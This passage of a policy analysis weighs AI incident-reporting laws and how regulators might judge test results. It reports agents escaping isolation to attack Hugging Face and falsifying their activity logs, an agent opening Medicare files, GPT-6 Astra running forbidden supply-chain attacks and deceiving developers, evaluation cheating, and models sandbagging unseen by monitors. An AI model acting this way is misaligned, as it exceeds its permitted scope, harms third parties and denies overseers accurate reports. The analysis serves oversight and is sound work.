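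The Commission has tried to fill the gap for general-purpose models with guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" to include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model, such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains a similar commitment. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because incident reports are meant to inform regulators about systemic risks, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

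### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 24-hour rule and otherwise allows 72 hours. California's November report recommends cutting the 15-day limit to 48 hours.

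The AI Act requires reports on general-purpose models "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept specific deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

Most of these periods start when the developer learns of the event. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 described the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't delay its report until it had finished investigating. Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The EU's rules for high-risk systems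 similarly require a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. They also let the provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which makes a short deadline easier to meet.

A 15-day reporting limit can let a developer release a model before the regulator learns of a problem with it. Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident ten days before it plans to publish a model's weights. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, it could publish on schedule and report the incident five days later. With a 48-hour limit, the state would learn of the incident at least eight days before publication. The longer limit is less harmful if the model stays on the company's own servers.

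A reporting deadline doesn't help while the developer is unaware of the incident. Counting the deadline from the date of the incident would be harsh on a company that had looked carefully and found nothing. LawAI proposes a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A regulator could then penalise a company for failing to monitor its agents, even if the company reported promptly once it found out.

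### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was the main attacker, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

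SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, because some agents falsified records of their activity during a test of hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI would also have had to accept that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether the internal model exceeded the computing threshold. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. In September the governor ordered officials to recommend a wider definition.

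Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would probably count as a loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July, or earlier if it had good reason to suspect its agents before 20 July.

On a literal reading of the AI Act, the attack was not a serious incident either, because it caused no physical damage. Under the Commission's interpretation it was a serious incident, and the Code's five-day limit for reporting it would have ended on 25 July. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, strengthens the case for a duty to report. LawAI argues that the report then had to cover the internal model too. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack, but if the internal model had acted alone, the company could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

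Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified the cause. A regulator might have shortened that gap by responding to the disclosure with a request that every major developer check its logs. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. A 48-hour deadline would have required it by 22 July.

### The Australian Medicare files

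On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

Opening files does not by itself cause bodily injury, so SB 53's first three categories almost certainly do not apply. The deception category would require evidence that the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act depends on whether "loss of control" includes a single agent that goes beyond what it is allowed to do. In the EU, the access might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission has not said how serious a breach must be or how closely it must be connected to Europe. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported this case to the AI Office.

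Even if a rule covered the incident, a delay of 84 days would not necessarily break it, because the reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. The last column of the table therefore counts back from 10 September to the earliest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the access and still reported in time. The row for California's proposal assumes that the 48 hours would also run from discovery.

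| Rule and time limit | Does it cover the Hugging Face attack? | Report due after discovery on 20 July | Does it cover the Medicare access? | Latest discovery date for a report on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 15 days | Probably not | 4 August | Almost certainly not | 26 August |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | Probably | 25 July | Unclear | 5 September |
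| FRONTIER Act: 72 hours | Probably | 23 July | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | 7 September |
| California's November proposal: 48 hours | Probably, if legislators add loss of control | 22 July | Depends on the new definition | 8 September |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, imminent danger to life or health: 24 hours | No | 21 July, if it applied | No known danger of this kind | 9 September |

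A report on 10 September would have missed every limit in the table if OpenAI discovered the access in June, and would have met only SB 53's limit if OpenAI discovered it on 1 September. The Medicare case is therefore a stronger argument for a duty to detect incidents than for any particular reporting deadline, unless OpenAI knew early and waited.

A report to one of these regulators might not have reached Australia anyway. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The Commission can share confidential information with authorities abroad if it has an arrangement with them. A simpler rule would require the developer to notify the affected organisation directly, as soon as it knows which one that is.

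### Whether reporting duties make incidents harder to see

Critics can object that mandatory reports reward developers for not looking for incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely finds more incidents, reports more of them and attracts more investigations than a careless competitor. SB 53 already has this weakness. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. As LawAI observes, a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

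The fear of consequences is realistic. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week that the state published its November report. The European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But that does not stop investigators from using the facts in the report.

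Aviation dealt with a similar problem after a TWA airliner approaching Washington in 1974 hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares lessons from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another recent violation may not receive it.

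LawAI suggests that a similar "safe harbor" could encourage AI developers to report incidents. It also recommends that California require developers to report near misses and any other incident they consider important for public safety. Penalties for failing to report these would be hard to enforce, because the duty depends on the developer's own opinion. Protection from punishment would therefore matter more for near misses than for theft of model weights or an attack on another company, which officials can define objectively.

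Anonymity would not work as well as it does in aviation, because only a few companies develop frontier models and a description of an incident would often reveal which company was involved. A regulator also needs to know which model is dangerous so that it can suspend the model if necessary. A workable safe harbour would therefore protect a company from a fine for an unintentional incident it reported promptly, but still let the regulator stop the model. It should not protect a company that concealed an incident. The FRONTIER Act treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, each with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million.

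Even if developers are protected, models may still learn to hide misbehaviour. A company that wants fewer incidents to report may train a model not to show the behaviour that its monitors detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often continued to cheat but stopped writing down the plan. A reporting duty does not require such training, but could make it more tempting to companies.

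A regulator should not rely only on what a model writes about its own actions. The falsified records in the Hugging Face attack show that such accounts can mislead even the developer. Network records that agents cannot alter are harder to fake. LawAI would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Regulators could also ask developers to disclose when they have trained a model against one of their own monitors, because a fall in reported incidents after such training might only mean that the monitor had stopped working.

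## Judging how much a warning sign proves

Once a warning sign reaches a regulator, someone has to judge how strongly it points to future harm. A high score on a hacking test, a bypassed safeguard and an agent caught outside its test environment are all warning signs, but different things still have to go wrong before each leads to injury or loss.

| Kind of warning sign | What testers or investigators have seen | What still has to happen before harm occurs |
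|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | A model can do something harmful, such as break into a protected network | Someone uses it for that purpose, or the model does so unprompted; the safeguards fail; the attack works on a real target |
| Tendency to misbehave | A model takes actions that its instructions forbid | The model behaves the same way outside the test, can reach real systems, has the skill to succeed, and nobody stops it in time |
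| Failed safeguard | Someone gets a model to give help that it should refuse | A malicious user finds the same method, the help makes a real difference, and the user carries out the plan |
| Near miss | A harmful chain of events started in the real world but stopped short of damage | A similar chain starts again, and the barrier or luck that broke the first one is missing |

A very capable model with sound safeguards may be fairly safe, and so may a weak model with broken ones. A regulator that has found one kind of warning sign should therefore look for evidence about the other steps needed for harm to occur.

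### Dangerous capabilities

The Zero Energy test produced one of the clearest capability results. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the remaining doubt is about how the models would perform against real networks.

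Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test differed from an attack on a real company. The simulated network was small, used no cloud services and lacked the latest software updates. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login details. The models only had to obtain the encoded password of one administrator account, not steal data or shut anything down. An attacker using the commercial version would have to get past its safeguards, find a way into the target and avoid the people defending it. Staying hidden may be the hardest part. In tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. Its evasion score had hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

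In biology, a person has to carry out the plan by hand, so a high test score is weaker evidence of real danger. AI models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The AI models had no safety filters, and staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

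Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A model that scores high on a biology test may therefore give novices little practical help.

But the trial does not prove that AI gives no help. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

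AISI had reported more worrying results in December 2025. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, because someone can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. AISI also said that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, but without a comparison group, that doesn't show how many would have succeeded anyway. For a regulator, the trial is better evidence of what mid-2025 models added, but it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can add.

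### Tendencies to misbehave

A capability test shows what a model can do when someone asks it to. Testers study a model's tendencies by giving it a legitimate task and watching whether it breaks the rules.

In September 2026 AISI reported such a test of GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the permitted scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block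 such activity.

These percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it lacked the skill to finish an attack. The figures are also less certain if they come from few runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the rates would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Astra's true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43%, but the gap between the two models would still be too large to attribute to chance.

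Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A developer could argue that AISI invited the attack by sending this reply. But the reply did not change the written scope, and a company that leaves an agent to work unattended might send a similar one.

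OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse when its task is to attack something. An authority should therefore give more weight to AISI's result when deciding whether to let Astra run security tests, and to OpenAI's when considering office software. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, but it acknowledges that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

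### Failed safeguards

Testers look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or arranging requests that makes a model give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found one for every system it had tested by December 2025, so finding one does little to distinguish a dangerous model from the rest. The effort needed to find one is more informative. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's experts needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next.

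Attackers can also try again after a failure. OpenAI tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. The success rate of its defences rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures from about 38 in 1,000 to about two. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and about an 88% chance in 1,000. A regulator should therefore ask how many attempts a user can make before the company notices and closes the account.

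A jailbreak is stronger evidence of danger when testers have already shown that the model has a dangerous capability. If a model can break into a hardened network, jailbreaking it removes one of the main barriers to using it in an attack, whereas jailbreaking a model that knows no more than a textbook does little more than embarrass its developer.

### Near misses

A near miss is strong evidence that a chain of events is possible, because most of the chain has happened. How much it proves depends on what stopped the rest. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat until it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but could have succeeded if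 the institute had built its systems less securely. A similar attempt might therefore succeed against an organisation with weaker defences.

A second incident reported by the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how counting individual actions can exaggerate a near miss. In July 2026 the institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempted supply-chain attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. But most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so the evidence is closer to one event than to 19.

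Test conditions also affect how much an incident proves. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet and disabled their hacking filters. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the product that ordinary customers use, but it is still good evidence about how the model behaves without its filters. Companies also run models without filters in some of their own tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one such test.

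### How a test can mislead in either direction

A test can make a dangerous model look safe if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, Astra could deliberately perform badly in a test without its monitors noticing. Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous, because a model that treats a simulation as a game may attack more freely than it would if real people could suffer. AISI named this awareness the main limitation of its supply-chain test, so the 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of behaviour outside a simulation.

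Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its ability. The AI Security Institute found that measured capability changes when testers let agents use more computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Even the fastest run needed about 20 million, judging by its cost. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens to save money would probably have recorded no successes, and might have concluded that the network was safe from the model.

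Artificial settings usually make attacks look too easy. The AI Security Institute noted that its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model whose activity is easy to detect can do well on such a network and fail against a company that is monitoring its systems. But many real organisations have weaker security than Zero Energy, so a regulator can't simply discount every simulated result.

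Scores may also depend on how testers count cheating. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves as a shortcut to the goal, such as searching the internet for the answer. Every model it checked tried this at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. When it asked models afterwards, they in fewer than half of cases described their cheating as wrong, so testers have to read the records.

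METR (2026) shows how much a test result can depend on how cheating is counted. It estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law allowed intervention at 24 hours, the counting rule could determine whether the law covered the model. Neither counting cheating as failure nor counting it as success is right for every purpose. A model that reaches its goal by breaking into the scoring system has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, but it has shown another skill that may worry a regulator more.

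### From a flag to a probability

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, meaning they would cause serious harm if nobody intervened. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 116 flagged models, 18 are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 15.5%.

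This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(dangerous | flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

The 90% is the share of dangerous models that the test flags. Someone who mistakes it for the share of flagged models that are dangerous might think that a flagged model is almost certainly dangerous.

Now suppose the regulator runs a second test with the same error rates on the 116 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first test's errors, it flags 90% of the 18 dangerous models, or 16.2 on average, and 10% of the 98 safe ones, or 9.8. The probability that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous is 16.2 out of 26, about 62%. If the second test clears the model instead, the two results cancel out and the probability falls back to 2%.

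A clear result on the first test would have lowered the probability to about 0.2%. That figure assumes the test catches 90% of dangerous models. If half of them recognised the test and behaved well, and the test caught 90% of the rest, a clear result would leave a probability of about 1.2%, more than five times as high.

### Why two similar tests are not independent

The second flag raises the probability to 62% only if a safe model wrongly flagged by the first test has no more than the usual 10% chance of being wrongly flagged by the second. Similar tests rarely meet this condition, because the feature that caused the first false alarm can cause another. Suppose both tests measure hacking skill with the safeguards switched off. A skilled model with excellent safeguards would be safe in practice, but both tests would tend to flag it.

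If the second test flags 60% of the safe models that the first one flagged and 95% of the dangerous ones, about 59 safe models and 17 dangerous ones remain, and the probability that one of them is dangerous is only 22.5%. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at 15.5%.

The table repeats the calculation for different shares of dangerous models, keeping the error rates the same.

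| Share of models that are dangerous | After one flag | After two flags from overlapping tests | After two flags from independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 50% | 61% | 90% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the error rates of a real AI test in this way, because too few models have caused serious harm, and experts disagree about how common dangerous models are. A regulator can still try a range of assumptions and check whether its conclusion changes. Whether 15.5% would be enough to justify an order depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

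AISI and Irregular both found GPT-6 Astra much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. Because the two organisations agree, a fault in one test is very unlikely to explain the result. But their agreement adds little evidence about whether attackers could misuse the commercial version, since both measured much the same ability. Trying to defeat the commercial safeguards would provide more evidence, as would checking the developer's records of how customers try to misuse the model. A well-guarded model would probably pass those checks even if it had shown strong hacking ability in both tests.

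### Watching the components of a dangerous capability

A regulator that waits until an AI system has a complete dangerous capability may have little time to respond. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose monitoring "precursory capabilities", the components from which a dangerous capability is built. They would place each component in a zone according to how close it is to a final "red line". Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about these components as soon as internal tests revealed them, and the institutes would protect the information more strictly as a model approached the line.

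Self-replication shows how this might work. To spread across the internet, a model would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, get access to another computer, install itself there and keep that access. If a model succeeds at each of these four steps half the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain only about 6% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the chain about 66% of the time. Someone who tested only the whole chain would see almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden rise, even if the model had been improving steadily at each step.

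Component tests can also show what is holding a model back. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer. But in late 2025, AISI still thought models were unlikely to self-replicate in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. A regulator that knew this would watch those two skills most closely.

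The main drawback of treating precursory capabilities as warning signs is that many of them are useful for ordinary work. Administrators install software on new computers every day, so a model isn't dangerous just because it does this well. A model may also reach the final capability through steps that nobody identified. Progress on individual steps may not lead to success on the whole task either. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI got further on most steps but did not finish the core sequence more often. Precursory capabilities are therefore better grounds for closer testing and information sharing than for stopping a model.

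### Company thresholds as triggers

Developers have already written down some capabilities they consider dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Frameworks like OpenAI's set capability thresholds and list the safeguards the company must have in place when a model reaches one. Lawmakers could use these thresholds as legal triggers, so that officials would not have to invent their own.

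OpenAI's framework classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the company's tests, its model Astra broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model itself. Before releasing the model, the company encrypted saved copies, monitored its internal use and paused work that did not comply.

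A company would find it hard to dispute a threshold that it had defined and declared met. The threshold also predates the case, so the company could not accuse officials of choosing it to target one product. But reaching the threshold shows only that a system has a certain capability. OpenAI maintains that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to sell, and a regulator that disagreed would need evidence about those safeguards.

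One objection to relying on these thresholds is that companies set them and can change them. A company could define danger so narrowly that no model would qualify, or revise the definition when a profitable model came close to meeting it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies also run many of the tests themselves, so a threshold that could lead to suspension would, like a reporting duty, give them a reason to test less thoroughly.

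Supporters can reply that a law could set a common minimum definition of the threshold instead of accepting each company's latest version, allow companies to be stricter, and let outside evaluators decide whether a model has reached it. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the number. A common minimum would largely solve the problem of self-serving definitions, but companies would still have an incentive to avoid finding out whether a model had reached the threshold. This is a reason to attach mild consequences to the declaration itself, such as outside testing and a duty to inform the regulator. An order to stop the model would then need further evidence, such as a finding that testers had defeated the safeguards.

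## Deciding whether to act now or wait, and how strongly

An authority may have good reason to restrict a model that is probably safe, such as one with a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. The decision depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do, how much of that damage the restriction would prevent, and how serious the restriction's own downsides are.

### The action threshold

The expected loss from a model is the probability that it causes harm (p) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A measure that removes a share r of the expected loss saves p × r × L on average. If the measure costs C, it is worth taking when

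p > C / (rL)

Suppose a restriction costs $50 million and halves the expected loss. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the restriction is worth its cost when the probability of that loss exceeds 50 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. The philosopher Price argues similarly in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this.

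To use the formula, an authority has to express deaths and injuries in money, as US agencies do when they assess safety rules. At $10 million per life, an attack that killed 1,000 people would count as a $10 billion loss, and the restriction in the example would be worth imposing if the chance of the attack were above 1%. A 10% chance is ten times that threshold, but too low for an American injunction.

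Whether a test is useful also depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, a flag raised the probability of danger from 2% to 15.5%, and a clear result lowered it to about 0.2%. If the threshold is 10%, the authority should act after a flag but not after a clear result. If the threshold is 0.1%, it should restrict the model after either result, and would need a better test before it could safely leave the model unrestricted.

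### Pausing while a test runs

Suppose that a released model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance each week of causing a $20 billion loss. A test that would show whether the model is dangerous takes a week, and a fully effective pause costs $50 million a week. If the model keeps running during the test, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × $20 billion, or $100 million. The pause costs half as much, so the authority should pause the model while it runs the test. The expected loss would equal the cost of the pause if the model had a 2.5% chance of being dangerous.

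The pause is worthwhile because the authority will keep the model off the market if the test shows it is dangerous. Without a test or a repair to the safeguards, a pause would mostly delay the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, similarly concludes that a pause makes little sense if nobody can learn about the harms during it, unless the worry is very serious.

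A long test weakens the case for pausing. A pause costs $50 million a week, but the expected loss from continued use grows more slowly each week, because a dangerous model would probably have caused the disaster already. If the disaster can happen only once, pausing is cheaper for any test of up to 16 weeks. At 17 weeks, the pause costs $850 million, and the expected loss from continued use is about $833 million.

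Harmless use is also evidence of safety. After seven weeks without a disaster, the probability that the model is dangerous would fall from 5% to just under 2.5%, and a pause would no longer be worth its cost. But the expected loss over those seven weeks is about $520 million, so a one-week test is a much cheaper way to learn whether the model is dangerous.

The calculation depends as much on how quickly harm would occur as on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If a dangerous model had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster each week, the expected loss from a week of use would be $10 million, and the authority should let the model run during the test. The weekly chance of disaster is probably harder to establish than the model's abilities.

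### Irreversibility and option value

When a choice can't be undone, a decision-maker has a reason to wait for more information before making it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked this out for environmental decisions in 1974. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a planner who can preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land now, she can still develop it later, when she knows more about the benefits of each choice.

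The option value is the difference between choosing after learning the facts and choosing now on the basis of averages:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E means the expected, or average, value. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the same choice as someone who doesn't, and will sometimes make a better one. The OECD calls this difference "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

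Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring $1 billion in benefits if the model is safe and $20 billion in losses if it is dangerous, and there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 0.98 × $1 billion − 0.02 × $20 billion, or $580 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But if a three-month test would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish only a safe one, which is worth $980 million on average before counting the cost of delay. The option value of waiting is therefore $400 million. If the delay reduced the benefits by a tenth, or $98 million on average, waiting would still be about $300 million better than publishing now.

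Delaying a model's release until it has been tested has much less option value if the company can still withdraw the model after a failed test, because the delay then avoids only the harm the model would do before it is withdrawn.

The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it in 1994 to a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows what price its product will fetch. By waiting, the firm may avoid spending money it can't recover. Fisher shows that their option value is mathematically the same as the one for land. A safety law can create similar costs if it forces developers to build expensive secure facilities that later prove unnecessary.

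Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers two kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy: unrecoverable compliance costs, which favour waiting, and permanent environmental damage, which favours acting early. In his simplest model, the cost of pollution to society changes unpredictably over time. With a 4% discount rate, no expected trend and 20% annual volatility, his formula implies that society should wait until that cost is twice the level at which action would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. At 40% volatility, society should wait until the cost is nearly four times that level.

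These multiples don't carry over to an emergency order against an AI model, because Pindyck's policy is permanent, its whole cost is unrecoverable, and the damage it addresses builds up gradually. An order that expires after two weeks commits society to much less, and an AI-assisted attack could do its damage in a day. The speed of learning matters too. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best in climate policy when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

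An authority should consider which choice would be harder to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than a short order against publication, so option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, favours the order. A permanent licensing system may be harder to reverse than the release of a model that its developer can withdraw, so the same reasoning may favour delaying the system. Even a short order can do permanent damage if it bankrupts a small developer.

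### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting is useful only if it produces information, and some information comes only from using the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that when regulators learn about harms from real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the dangers over time. It also finds that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

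Gans's argument is strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to correct, such as biased or inaccurate answers. It is weak for rare disasters, because regulators might not learn anything clear about the risk until one happens.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator and either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. They find that, whatever private information the company has, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. When the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, society keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives later.

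For an AI model on a company's servers, such a cap could limit the number of users or how long an agent may work unattended. The regulator could gradually raise the cap if monitoring found no serious problems. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume perfect enforcement, which is impossible once a developer has published the model's weights. A small trial may also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person.

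The timing of a pause also matters if researchers use it to improve safety methods. In the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier pause protects more of the later development, but some of what researchers learn may become outdated as AI systems improve. If half of their knowledge remains useful after each unit of progress, only an eighth remains useful after three units. Stronger AI systems may also make safety research more productive, which favours pausing later. An early pause is best in the model if research is equally productive throughout and its results remain fully useful.

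### A ladder of measures

An authority can start by demanding information, then require extra tests, limit access, and finally halt release, internal use or training. The threshold for acting is lower for less burdensome measures, provided they remove enough of the risk to justify the burden.

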